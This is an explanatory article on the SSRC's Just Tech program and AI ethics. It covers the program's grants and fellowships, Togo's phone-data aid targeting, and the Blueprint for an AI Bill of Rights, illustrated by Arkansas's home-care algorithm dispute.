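# SSRC Just Tech in debates over AI harms, ethics and governance

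## How Just Tech began and what it counts as harm, 2017 to 2021

Just Tech is a program on technology and society at the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an independent US nonprofit, founded in 1923, that funds and organizes social research. The program began with small research grants in 2020 and later added a fellowship and an online platform. It focuses on how technology, including artificial intelligence, affects people's rights and livelihoods, especially among groups that already face discrimination or poverty. That emphasis puts it closer to the field of AI ethics than to AI safety. Alondra Nelson, the sociologist who led the SSRC while Just Tech took shape, later led the White House team that wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding federal document published in 2022.

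The SSRC's board announced Nelson's appointment as president in February 2017, and she held the post until 2021. In those years the council expanded its work on digital technology. Its new projects included MediaWell, a platform on disinformation research, and an effort to give academics access to Facebook data.

Just Tech began in the same period, and the idea came partly from outside the SSRC. By the Social Science Research Council's own account, two large US philanthropies, the Ford and MacArthur Foundations, convened a committee in 2019 that conceived a new kind of fellowship for people working on technology and social justice. Its 22 members included Nelson, Ruha Benjamin and Safiya Umoja Noble. The SSRC later hosted the fellowship and built the wider program around it. In September 2020 the Ford Foundation approved $300,000 for the council, partly to plan the fellowship and partly for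 work on Covid-19, surveillance and human rights.

### Basic terms

AI ethics is research and advocacy on fairness, accountability, privacy, labor and power in AI systems. Someone in the field might ask whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, and who is responsible if it does. Much of the work concerns present harms, meaning harms caused by systems already in use, such as a wrongful arrest after a false face match.

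AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Historically, it has focused on advanced systems and catastrophic risks, such as a system escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values people intend it to have. It is a large part of safety work but not all of it, because a system that does exactly what its user wants can still do great damage if the user wants the wrong thing.

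AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and practices that direct how people build and use AI. Ethics and safety researchers both work on it, but they often focus on different dangers.

The Social Science Research Council (SSRC) states Just Tech's goals in broad terms, writing of "the public impact of new technologies" and of advancing "social, political, and economic rights". These terms cover contact-tracing apps and home internet connections as well as AI, and some of the early grants had little to do with AI.

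### The justice-centered argument

A justice-centered approach judges a technology first by who gains from it, whom it harms and who decides, with attention to groups already at a disadvantage. Noble and Benjamin had set out much of the thinking behind this approach before the SSRC made its first Just Tech grant.

In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Noble, a scholar of information studies, examined commercial search engines. Noble argued that search results, which people tend to treat as neutral, are biased against people of color, particularly Black women and girls, and that outsiders cannot see how the company ranks the results. Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, widened the claim in *Race After Technology* (2019), arguing that software that looks neutral can repeat or deepen a racial hierarchy, and that its apparent neutrality makes the result harder to challenge. Benjamin called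 this pattern the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced racial segregation in the United States and Michelle Alexander's book *The New Jim Crow*. Cases like those in the two books can show how such harm comes about, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it does.

The general argument starts with the past records in which machine-learning systems find patterns. Many of those records come from institutions that treated people unequally. For example, if police have patrolled one neighborhood more heavily than another, they will have made more arrests there, and a model that predicts crime from arrests will rate it as more dangerous whether or not more crime takes place there. If officials respond to that rating by sending extra patrols, police make more arrests, and the next version of the model learns from those arrests.

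Even if the data were perfect, it would still matter who has to live under the system. Governments often apply automated checks to people who cannot easily refuse them, such as welfare claimants. If only poor people are subject to a tool, all its errors fall on them, even if its error rate is the same for everyone. In *Announcing the Recipients of the Just Tech Covid-19 Rapid-Response Grants*, the Social Science Research Council made a version of this point about the pandemic, writing that the communities the virus hit hardest were also "often the least protected from surveillance and data overreach".

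The next part of the argument is that engineers who never meet the people a system will affect lack those people's knowledge, so they design it around assumptions that prove wrong in everyday use. One team of Just Tech grantees, writing for the Social Science Research Council, described technical experts as often "disconnected from the communities in which their technology will be deployed". On this view, neither better data alone nor a fairer choice of where to use the tool would fix the problem.

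The argument gives reasons to expect harm from an automated system, but no reason yet to think the system is worse than what it replaces. Caseworkers also make mistakes and hold prejudices, and a simple rule like "pay everyone in the poorest districts" will miss poor people who live elsewhere. Researchers have to measure case by case whether the algorithm does more harm than the alternative.

### The Covid-19 grants of 2020

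The Social Science Research Council (SSRC) first offered funding for such work under the Just Tech name in response to the pandemic. The council argued in its *Just Tech Covid-19 Rapid-Response Grants RFP* (2020), issued on July 1, that disasters from Hurricane Katrina onward have tended to worsen existing inequalities, and that hurried choices about tracking and data would shape political and social risks for years. It offered $5,000 to $10,000 for up to six months of research expenses. Applicants could live in any country but needed a PhD in a social science or a related field, and they had to use remote methods because of lockdowns. The larger awards were for partnerships between people who might not otherwise work together, such as academics and practitioners.

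The suggested topics give a fair picture of what the program counted as a possible harm:

- contact tracing and public health surveillance
- voting access during lockdowns
- disparities in how institutions collect and use health data
- the digital divide in remote work, education and public health
- insecure work in the tech industry and the gig economy
- remote organizing and social movements
- the effect of predictive algorithms on welfare and policing

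Most of these are losses of money, services, privacy or political voice that people could already be suffering in 2020. None concerns the behavior of a future, more capable AI system. The PhD requirement is slightly at odds with the argument for listening to affected people, because at this stage they could join the research as partners or interviewees but rarely lead it.

Ford and MacArthur paid for the grants. That fall the SSRC announced a set of projects, adding to eight that Just Tech had already supported through a larger Covid-19 competition. One team studied how people of color and other heavily policed groups experienced contact tracing. Another studied how queer people in South Korea coped with surveillance on social media. A third examined San Francisco's use of electronic medical records to find homeless people the city could move into hotels. The council also funded work on the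 benefits of technology, including a study of Brooklyn organizers who used digital platforms to resist gentrification.

The Social Science Research Council's *Surveillance and the 'New Normal' of Covid-19* (2021) shows the same mixture of alarm and interest. It came out of two months of weekly meetings among 40 experts, and Nelson wrote the foreword as the council's president. The council warned that governments seldom give up powers they acquire in an emergency, and that emergency monitoring could further harm vulnerable groups if it became permanent. It acknowledged that digital contact tracing can sometimes protect privacy better than manual tracing. The council also worried that smartphone tracing leaves out people without smartphones. This problem, a matter of exclusion more than surveillance, arose in a sharper form in West Africa.

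### Who gets the money: cash transfers in Togo

In April 2020 the government of Togo launched an emergency cash program called Novissi. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census dated from 2011. At first it used the occupations listed in the voter roll to identify and pay informal workers around the capital. When officials wanted to reach the rural poor, they turned to researchers who could estimate poverty from satellite images and phone records.

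One of those researchers was Joshua Blumenstock of the University of California, Berkeley, who then received a Just Tech grant with Zoe Kahn, a doctoral student there. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the grant, Blumenstock had already helped the government develop the algorithms. The grant instead funded work to ask Togolese people what might go wrong and write this up as short "social impact scenarios" for engineers and officials.

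The evaluation of the algorithm, *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022), appeared in *Nature*. Blumenstock co-wrote it, but Kahn did not. It describes a selection in two stages. Satellite-based estimates of wealth first identified the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units. The team then surveyed thousands of phone subscribers about their circumstances, matched the answers to records of how each person used the phone, and trained a model to predict poverty from those records. The model scored every subscriber, and those with the lowest scores qualified for aid. There was money for 29 percent of the people registered in those cantons.

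The authors' main test was the exclusion error: of the people who really are among the poorest 29 percent, what share does a method wrongly turn away? Since every method had the same number of places to give out, each poor person turned away also meant a place for somebody better off. These are the rates that follow from their results, for the rural program and for a simulated nationwide one:

| Method of choosing recipients | Rural program | Simulated national program |
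|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers first (Novissi's original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupation first (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Index of household assets (not feasible in 2020) | 70% | 46% |
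| Poverty probability index (not feasible in 2020) | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test (not feasible in 2020) | no data | 37% |

In the rural program, the algorithm beat every method the government could have used, so anyone who objected to it on principle would have had to defend a rule that turned away more of the poorest. But it still missed over half of them, and across the whole country, paying farm workers first would have done slightly better. So would a proxy means test, which estimates a household's poverty from a survey of its characteristics, if Togo had had the register to run one. The 37 percent figure makes that test look better than it is, because Blumenstock and his coauthors calibrated the test on the same survey they used to judge it. They were also assessing a system they had helped build, which is a reason for some caution, though they published the comparisons that went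 against it.

In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues later compared targeting methods in Togo and Bangladesh and again found proxy means tests the most accurate. Phone-based selection was more cost-effective when a program's budget was small relative to the number of households it had to screen.

*Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces*, by Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of cash transfers in Togo in which recipients reported better food security and mental health. It therefore matters who was never scored. In rural Togo, 71 percent of men but only 33 percent of women owned a phone in 2018–2019. Applicants also needed a voter card, and more than a quarter of those who tried to register by phone did not succeed. The 53 percent figure leaves out people without phones because the survey behind it reached only subscribers.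 Choosing recipients by district would not have helped them either, because the government sent the money by phone whatever rule it used. Aiken and colleagues also checked for bias, again only among households with an active phone number. They found that the algorithm did not systematically exclude women or particular ethnic groups, and that choosing by place produced the largest disparities.

The Just Tech interviews found problems that an error rate does not measure. In their essay for the Social Science Research Council, the grantees reported that Togolese villagers often share phones, but the system assumed each phone had one owner. One woman was keeping money in her mobile account for an elder who had no phone, so her balance made her look richer than she was. Another participant explained that neighbors pool money in a single account to pay for a sick person's care, and that she might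 refuse to help if a high balance could make her lose aid. Even an algorithm that scored everyone correctly at the time could discourage that kind of help over time.

The villagers' views on privacy were less predictable. In *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024) asked 32 people in rural Togo what they would want to keep private. Fourteen mentioned shame if others learned they were short of money, and nine mentioned jealousy if others learned they were doing well. They feared spouses and neighbors finding out, and hardly mentioned surveillance by the state, which was prominent in the SSRC's work on the pandemic. One man was content for the government to see his transactions because "they can't envy me". The sample is small, and participants often mistook the interviewers for Novissi staff at first, which may have led them to describe the government more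 favorably than they really saw it. Thirteen participants also heard hypothetical scenarios. All thirteen opposed using phone data to force the poorest people to work, and all accepted using it to give the poorest people cash, provided it was accurate, though ten pointed to ways in which it might not be.

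## Who the fellowship funds and how communities take part, 2021 to 2026

On November 9, 2021, the SSRC opened applications for a fellowship that could pay people from affected communities to run their own projects. The villagers in Togo, by contrast, could tell researchers what worried them but did not choose the questions or control the budget. The fellowship dropped the PhD requirement of the 2020 grants. First-round applicants needed either a college-level credential or a record of success in their field, according to fundsforNGOs, a site that lists funding opportunities.

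### What fellows received

Fellows in the first three cohorts received $100,000 a year for two years, and they could spend it as they liked. They had to spend 36 hours a week on the fellowship. People with permanent jobs had to be able to take leave, or buy themselves out of teaching, for at least one of the two years.

For the third cohort, the SSRC also offered up to $30,000 for needs such as health care, dependents, equipment and workspace, and separately funded joint projects by fellows. The council did not insure fellows, so this extra money mattered to anyone who would lose an employer's health plan by taking leave. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the funders, described the aim in *Holistic Fellowship for Social Justice Research in Tech* as investing in researchers' "entire person" as well as their work.

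These terms fit the justice-centered argument fairly well. A delivery driver or community organizer may know something about a technology that its engineers do not, but still needs an income while doing the research. The small grants of 2020 could pay for interviews but not replace a salary.

Fellows could also change their plans, as the SSRC told first-round applicants that their proposals would not bind them. This freedom is useful when the people a fellow works with raise a problem that the proposal missed. It also makes the program hard to evaluate from outside, because the announced projects are not promised results. The SSRC later defined the fellowship's success as building "strong communities of thought and practice".

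### Who the SSRC chose

The first call drew 600 applications. Thirty-five reviewers assessed them, and a selection committee chose six fellows, as Just Tech (2022) announced that June. Just Tech's 2023 announcement named seven more, chosen from over 300 applicants, and its 2024 announcement named ten, chosen from over 800. The SSRC had planned for eight in that last group. It accepted about one applicant in 43 in the 2023 round, the least competitive of the three.

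The 23 fellows include professors, artists, organizers, a civil rights attorney and a sex worker who researches online surveillance. Kim Gallon, founder of COVID Black, a group on racial health disparities, planned a framework for designing health information technology. Todd Whitney, a journalist and technologist, planned air quality monitors built with community input. Fernanda Rosa planned to study internet infrastructure and control of data in Indigenous communities in southern Mexico.

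Only a minority of the project descriptions mention AI by name: none of the six in the first cohort, two of the seven in the second, and three of the ten in the third. Several in the first cohort do, however, concern surveillance or automated decisions.

### The online platform

The SSRC launched Just Tech's online platform on March 1, 2022, three months before it named the first fellows. Nelson, by then an official at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), spoke at the online launch event. Benjamin and Noble then talked with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google. The SSRC promised that the platform would offer expert reviews of research on particular topics, essays and interviews, profiles of people in the field, a free database of citations and a calendar of events.

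The platform reaches well beyond the fellows, so an article on it is not necessarily a product of the fellowship. Just Tech attributes the views in its articles to their authors, not to the council, unless it directly states otherwise. It still publishes work on present harms and hidden labor. In *Behind the Curtain*, Miller (2026) described engineers who spent months trying to get a humanoid robot to open a bottle. The one success became a second of footage in a demonstration video. Miller writes about the human work that is hidden when people call such a machine autonomous.

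### The work of four fellows

Chris Gilliard, a community college professor and privacy advocate, joined the first cohort with a plan to classify new kinds of surveillance by their social effects. In October 2022, a few months into the fellowship, *The Atlantic* published Gilliard's essay "The Rise of 'Luxury Surveillance'". It compares devices that people buy to monitor themselves or their homes, such as smartwatches and doorbell cameras, with devices that authorities impose, such as ankle monitors. Gilliard argued that the first kind makes constant tracking seem normal, including for people who never chose it. Gilliard and David Golumbia had set out the idea in a 2021 essay, before the fellowship began. Gilliard reasons from products and their uses, and does not measure how often smartwatch owners come to accept the surveillance of others.

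Clarence Okoh, a civil rights attorney, planned to study policing technology and Black students in school systems with a history of discrimination. In 2024 the Center for Law and Social Policy, an anti-poverty organization where Okoh worked, published Okoh's report *Dangerous Data*. It warns that monitoring tools and student records can draw young people into the criminal justice system. The report is a legal and policy analysis for communities and advocates. It can identify how information in a school database reaches police, but estimating how many students this affects would take data from many districts.

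Two later fellows did their best-known work on AI labor before the award. Adrienne Williams, a labor organizer and former Amazon delivery driver, wrote "The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence" with Milagros Miceli and Gebru for the magazine *Noema* in 2022, the year before she joined Just Tech. They connected the low-paid people who label data and moderate content with the drivers and warehouse workers whom automated systems monitor, and argued that AI ethics should prioritize supporting workers' organizing across borders. For the fellowship, Williams planned a calculator to estimate the wages that Amazon drivers lose through surveillance technology. Drivers could use the estimate in a dispute with their employer, provided they could get reliable records of hours and deductions.

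Julian Posada of Yale University joined the fellowship in 2024 to study human labor and data production for AI in Latin America. Miceli and Posada had already studied this in *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), using interviews and clients' written instructions to data workers. They found that clients use the instructions to impose their own view of how to classify the world, and that workers who depend on the income have little room to question it.

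The SSRC has published more about plans than about results. In May 2025 it still described every project on its fellowship page in the future tense, including those of the first cohort, whose two years had ended in 2024. Some fellows may have achieved much more than the page shows, but readers cannot use it to compare plans with outcomes.

### Does participation make technology better?

Community participation means giving people affected by a technology a part in studying, designing or governing it. According to the University of Washington's *PhD Student Jay Cunningham named Just Tech Fellow* (2023), Cunningham, a doctoral student in the second cohort, was founding a nonprofit called With TrUSt, including a research coalition led by Black community members, to challenge racist assumptions in AI systems and their data. The project's premise was that involving the communities most at risk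 can reduce harm.

Communities can sometimes tell engineers things that are missing from their data. Villagers in Togo, for example, described shared phone accounts, which the phone records could not show. To fix the algorithm, somebody still has to change the model or the rules, and then check that fewer poor people lose out.

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues came closer to such a check in *WeBuildAI* (2019). They worked with a nonprofit that sends surplus food to charities and other recipients. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of how they would share out the food, and an algorithm treated the models' rankings as votes. Lee and colleagues found that the process improved participants' sense of fairness and the distribution of the food. However, because they compared the algorithm's choices with past human decisions, the gain might have come partly from using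 any consistent rule at all. We therefore can't tell from this result how much better the algorithm was than one engineers could have written alone.

Critics of participation object to the terms on which organizations obtain affected people's knowledge, but do not usually deny that this knowledge is useful. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues pointed out that people already take part in machine learning all the time, for example by labeling images when they solve a puzzle to enter a website. Most get no pay and may not know they are doing it. Organizations also consult people briefly, often after making the main decisions, and can then claim public support for a product that has hardly changed. Sloane and colleagues called this "participation-washing" and argued for long-term relationships that also benefit participants.

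In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues similarly warned that a company can use participation to collect better data or gain legitimacy while keeping control of the system. One of their more hopeful cases was Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that gathered Māori-language recordings for speech technology and kept control of them. The community could decide who used the recordings and for what, and could refuse companies that wanted them.

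The fellowship addresses the complaint about unpaid work most directly, because it pays fellows $100,000 a year to work on their own projects. But each award goes to one person, and the SSRC does not accept applications from groups. Neighbors who attend a workshop or drivers who share their pay records get paid only if the fellow budgets for it.

Fellows choose their own questions, so they can start before a company or agency asks for comments on a system, and they can conclude that it should not be built at all. But several chose technologies already in use, such as school surveillance and the monitoring of drivers. They can document the damage and press for changes, but they had no part in the original design decisions.

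The fellowship does least to address imbalances of power. Independent funding protects a fellow from a company that dislikes the findings, but it gives the fellow no right to see the company's data or veto its product. It is also unclear whom a fellow represents, because panels of experts, rather than the communities, choose people with strong records from hundreds of applicants. A fellow may know a community well and still disagree with many of its members, who have no formal way to replace the fellow.

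### How the wording changed

The SSRC's description of the fellowship has become less explicit about inequality. The clearest evidence comes from comparing two copies of the June 2022 announcement of the first fellows, one in the Ford Foundation's *The Just Tech Fellowship Names Its Inaugural Class* (2022) and one on Just Tech's site as of December 2025.

| Ford's copy | Just Tech's copy in December 2025 |
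|---|---|
| "tech and social justice" | "tech and society" |
| "radically different tech futures that embrace joy, hope, self-determination, and equity" | "different tech futures" |
| "35 tech and social justice experts" | "35 tech experts" |
| "questions of power, equity, and the public impact of new technologies" | "questions about the public impact of new technologies" |
| "centering the perspectives of historically marginalized communities" | "pursuing solutions that advance social, political, and economic rights" |

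Almost all the differences between Just Tech's copy and Ford's are in passages written in the SSRC's own voice. Just Tech's copy keeps the MacArthur president's call for technology "rooted in equity and justice" and describes fellows' projects on racial discrimination and disability justice in the same words.

The second cohort's announcement shows the same pattern. The University of Washington repeated the sentence about power, equity and marginalized communities in July 2023, but by November 6, 2025, the sentence was missing from the June 2023 announcement on Just Tech's site. The SSRC used the "power, equity" wording again in a November 2023 webinar notice, which was still on its main website in April 2025. Most likely, someone edited the older announcements on Just Tech's site by late 2025. The site may also have carried a milder version from the start, because the SSRC runs it separately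 from its main website.

The program's stated goals also changed. One goal in the call for the second cohort was to "center historically marginalized perspectives". By November 2025, the SSRC said instead that the program centered researchers and practitioners whose work is often undervalued or underrepresented, a description that could fit an overlooked scholar from any background. A year later, the SSRC said the program focused on approaches to technology that "reflect public needs and values". The SSRC gave no reason for these changes in the notices and program pages, and their timing alone does not explain them.

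### How the rules changed

The eligibility rules matter more than the publicity because applicants learn from them whom the program wants. The first call had no clause favoring applicants from marginalized groups, at least in the copy from fundsforNGOs, although SSRC chose "Crisis and Reparation" as its theme and asked how such groups' experience could inform design. For the second cohort, whose applications closed in January 2023, SSRC included such a clause in its *Just Tech Fellowship Call for Applications*. It lengthened the list of groups for the third cohort in its *Call for Applications Just Tech Fellowship*. It then left the clause out of the 2027 call, which opened on April 27, 2026, and appears in SSRC's *About the Just Tech Fellowship*.

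| | 2023 cohort | 2024 cohort | 2027 cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalized groups | Seeks to center people from groups including Black, Latinx, Indigenous, LGBTQIA+ and disabled people | Same aim, adding Asian American and Pacific Islander people and religious minorities | No clause |
| Education | Degree or track record | No formal requirement | No formal requirement |
| Experience | Record of work on technology, power and social justice | Such a record encouraged; early-career applicants welcome | Engagement with questions about technology and society |
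| Selection criteria | Must center "historically minoritized or racialized perspectives" | Same | Quality of the work and project, ability to finish it, public engagement, fit and collaboration |
| Time | 36 hours a week | 36 hours a week | About 10 hours a week |

The clause for 2023 and 2024 expressed a preference and did not bar anyone else from applying. Removing it does not exclude the people it named, but the 2027 criteria no longer include an instruction for reviewers to look for their perspectives. The SSRC now asks for "community-grounded" work, which could mean a project led by people whom a technology has harmed, or one in which an outside researcher works closely with almost any group.

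### The 2027 fellowship

Fellows in the 2027 cohort will receive up to $60,000 for one year, from January to December. The SSRC plans to choose up to ten fellows and to provide mentoring, monthly online meetings and one in-person workshop. Fellows must submit a midterm and a final report, but they do not have to account for their spending. They may apply for up to $5,000 for joint projects, and some will get a smaller award for a second year.

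According to the council, the new terms should give people enough support and freedom to make progress on an ambitious project in a short time. Ten awards at the maximum would cost $600,000, compared with $2 million in basic awards for the ten fellows of 2024.

The new award is generous for the hours required. At 10 hours a week, $60,000 comes to about $115 an hour, not counting time in meetings, compared with roughly $53 under the old terms. The SSRC now expects fellows to keep their jobs, which suits a professor with a flexible schedule and may also suit an organizer who could never have taken two years away. It is a poor fit for a full-time delivery driver who doesn't have 10 spare hours a week. The SSRC provides no health insurance and no longer advertises a separate fund for health care or dependents, so fellows would have to pay for these out of the award.

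The third cohort's term was due to end on June 30, 2026, leaving a six-month gap before the next cohort. The SSRC said it would notify applicants in November. As of early December 2026, it had not publicly named the 2027 fellows.

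## Alondra Nelson and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2021 to 2026

Alondra Nelson is the clearest connection between Just Tech and federal policy. In 2021 Nelson left the SSRC presidency for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), where she became the deputy director responsible for science and society. OSTP advises the US president but cannot make laws or regulations.

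In October of that year, Nelson and Eric Lander, then OSTP's director, published an article in *Wired* calling for a bill of rights for an AI-powered world. Haven (2022) recalled in *How to Read the White House's Blueprint* that Nelson argued the country should "clarify the rights and freedoms we expect data-driven technologies to respect". The article ended by inviting the public to write in to an email address it provided.

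### A year of consultation

The White House OSTP spent about a year collecting opinions. It lists six panel discussions it held with outside groups such as the Center for American Progress and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. It also received 130 written responses to a request for information on biometrics, meaning technologies such as face recognition that identify or analyze people from their bodies or behavior. About 300 people attended two listening sessions on the same subject.

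In Nelson and Green's podcast conversation *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (2026), Nelson said that every member of the team kept two hours free each Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked. The callers included rabbis and high school students. The team received fewer emails from the public than it expected, though Nelson suspected that White House spam filters had blocked many of them.

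The participants disagreed on many issues. Clearview AI and Palantir responded to the biometrics request, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and Data for Black Lives. OSTP met with Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Warehouse Worker Resource Center. The lists of respondents and meetings don't show whose advice OSTP took.

Some of the panelists' suggestions resemble the final text. Speakers on social welfare wanted people to be able to opt out of automated systems and deal with a person. Speakers on criminal justice wanted agencies to pay communities for advice before anyone built the technology. White House OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) calls for consulting "diverse communities, stakeholders, and domain experts", but its short statement of that protection does not mention paying them.

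### The five protections

OSTP released the Blueprint on October 4, 2022, the day after Nelson's term as the office's acting director ended. In the launch statement, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, wrote that developers too often build algorithms without "the input of the people who will have to live with their results". They set out five protections:

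- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should consult affected people, test a system before using it and keep monitoring it.
- **Protection from algorithmic discrimination.** Designers should check whether a system treats groups unequally and correct it if it does.
- **Data privacy.** Systems should have built-in safeguards against abusive data practices, and people should have a say in how others use data about them.
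- **Notice and explanation.** People should know that an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach someone who can quickly fix a problem.

The Blueprint applies to automated systems that have the potential to meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. It would cover a simple formula that decides who gets a mortgage, but not a spam filter, which normally lacks that potential.

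OSTP deliberately avoided defining AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint, told Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that companies call the same statistical method AI when they want to sell it and something else when they would rather not discuss it. A test based on impact applies whatever a company calls its system, but somebody still has to judge which effects are "meaningful", and OSTP had no power to settle disputes about that.

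Most of the Blueprint's 73 pages are a technical companion. Sorelle Friedler of OSTP explained its layout at a December 2022 event, transcribed in Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). For each protection, the companion gives examples of past harm, then practical steps that developers and agencies should take, and then examples of those steps already in use. For discrimination, the harm might be a hiring tool that learns to prefer people who resemble the current staff. The steps include measuring and reducing disparities between groups.

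### How the protections apply to home care in Arkansas

Nelson and colleagues wrote that the Blueprint was partly for "older Americans denied critical health benefits because of an algorithm change". A dispute of this kind began in Arkansas in 2016.

Arkansas's ARChoices program uses Medicaid money to pay for help with tasks such as dressing and bathing, so that disabled and frail older people can stay out of nursing homes. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In January 2016 the state gave that decision to an algorithm. A nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but software then sorted the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

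The plaintiffs said they had lost an average of 43 percent of their hours of help, according to Justia's summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's 2017 decision, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. Before the change, disabled adults under 65 could get up to 56 hours a week. A 43 percent cut from that maximum would remove about 24 hours a week, or more than three hours a day.

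According to *ARChoices*, a guide by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas, a state review found that 47 percent of beneficiaries, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours by May 2016. Some others gained hours. The state did not publish the size of the gains and losses, so the plaintiffs' 43 percent cut may be much larger than the typical one.

**Safe and effective systems.** Proper testing would probably have exposed several faults. The state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set each group's hours. At a federal trial, its software and the founder of the classification system produced different results for the same client. The state kept no regular statistics on how many people's hours the algorithm cut, so it could not monitor the effects well.

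**Algorithmic discrimination.** It is unclear whether the algorithm discriminated. Everyone in the program was old or disabled, so a useful test would have compared people with different disabilities or levels of need. Legal Aid suspected that the most severely disabled people had lost the most, because most of the roughly 100 people who came to it had been receiving at least 40 hours. But this group may not have been representative, since people with the largest cuts had the most reason to call a lawyer.

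Data privacy mattered least here. The questions covered intimate matters such as toilet use and skin sores, but the lawsuits were about what the state decided and how it told people. Some control over the data would still have helped. Legal Aid warned that nurses sometimes recorded answers incorrectly, and a wrong answer could put someone in a group with fewer hours.

The plaintiffs won mainly on **notice and explanation**. Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, sued in federal court. The judge found that the state had not given her enough information about why it was cutting her hours, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*. She lost her claim that the program lacked standards people could find out, according to Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016).

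Seven beneficiaries then sued in state court over how the state had adopted the algorithm. In May 2018 the judge barred its use for anyone in the program until the state adopted the rule properly. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* acknowledges that the judge found the public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. Better notices alone might not have explained much, because the responsible director and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm.

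**Human alternatives.** Beneficiaries could already appeal to a hearing officer. Those who appealed within 10 days kept their old hours until the hearing but owed the state for the extra care if they lost, a serious risk for someone on a low income.

The plaintiffs wanted nurses to make the decisions again. A federal Medicaid official refused, saying the government would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*. The official had a reasonable concern, since two nurses might give different numbers of hours to people with the same needs. But an agency can use a formula for the first decision and let a nurse correct it when the result is clearly wrong.

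The state later adopted a new rule with proper notice, and the judge lifted the ban. The Arkansas Supreme Court then dismissed the state's appeal as moot, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

The plaintiffs stopped the algorithm with ordinary law, years before the Blueprint existed, but only after it had cut people's care. They won because of how the state announced the change, and the rulings did not settle how many hours of care a person needs. An agency that followed the Blueprint would have had to study that question first, but nobody could have sued an agency for ignoring the Blueprint.

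### The evidence for a link to Just Tech

The Blueprint's test of impact and its call to consult communities fit Just Tech's justice-centered approach. OSTP also recognized harm to whole communities, which US law has often neglected in favor of harm to individuals.

Timnit Gebru, who spoke at the launch of Just Tech's platform, was also on OSTP's panel about AI and democratic values. OSTP invited people who investigate present harms for a living, such as Surya Mattu of The Markup, a newsroom that reports on technology. The day after the Blueprint came out, Just Tech reposted the opening of the launch statement on its site.

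However, the SSRC does not appear in OSTP's published lists of panel co-hosts, respondents to the biometrics request or participants in meetings. Data & Society, another research organization, is on two of the three lists. Its comment to OSTP urged the government to "center community and justice-informed uses of algorithmic systems", and Haven, writing for the organization, noted that the Blueprint cites its work on assessing algorithms' impact. A similar comment or citation would be evidence that Just Tech contributed to the Blueprint.

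The fellowship also had little time to contribute to the Blueprint. The SSRC named its first fellows in June 2022, less than four months before the Blueprint appeared, so their projects had barely begun. The 2020 grants and the report on pandemic surveillance came early enough that they could have influenced it, but the consultation records do not show that OSTP used them.

The lists do not rule out influence through Nelson, who could have drawn on what SSRC researchers had said without inviting the SSRC to a meeting. But Nelson may equally have brought the same long-held ideas to both jobs. In a 2002 essay, Nelson had already questioned whether access to technology would by itself reduce inequality. Nelson has also said of the Blueprint's protections that "there was nothing there that anyone hadn't said before" in AI policy. It is reasonable to say that Just Tech and the Blueprint came out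 of the same body of thought and that Nelson helped shape both, but there is no good evidence that one produced the other.

### Objections to the Blueprint

Critics most often complained that the Blueprint had no legal force. Venkatasubramanian agreed that it was not binding, but replied that OSTP cannot make law and that waiting for a statute might have meant publishing nothing. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who supported the document overall, thought it was probably a mistake to call something advisory a bill of rights.

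Officials expected each agency to enforce the ideas in its own sector, according to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022). Health officials would deal with medical algorithms, for instance, and housing officials with housing discrimination. Some of this work had started. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022) mentioned guidance on how disability law applies to hiring algorithms, and tougher enforcement of rules that make employers report some surveillance of workers.

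Engler liked this approach because agencies know their own fields, but pointed out that an agency with no interest in the problem would do nothing. Agencies' existing powers also have gaps. Engler explained that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can act against an employer that uses a discriminatory hiring tool, but not against the company that sells it.

Civil rights advocates objected more strongly to a legal disclaimer that seemed to exempt law enforcement and national security. At the Brookings event, Harlan Yu of Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, said these were the areas where people most needed protection. Jerome Greco, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, described how police can use face recognition to pick a suspect and then show that person's photo to a witness. Prosecutors rely on the witness at trial, so the defense can never challenge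 the software.

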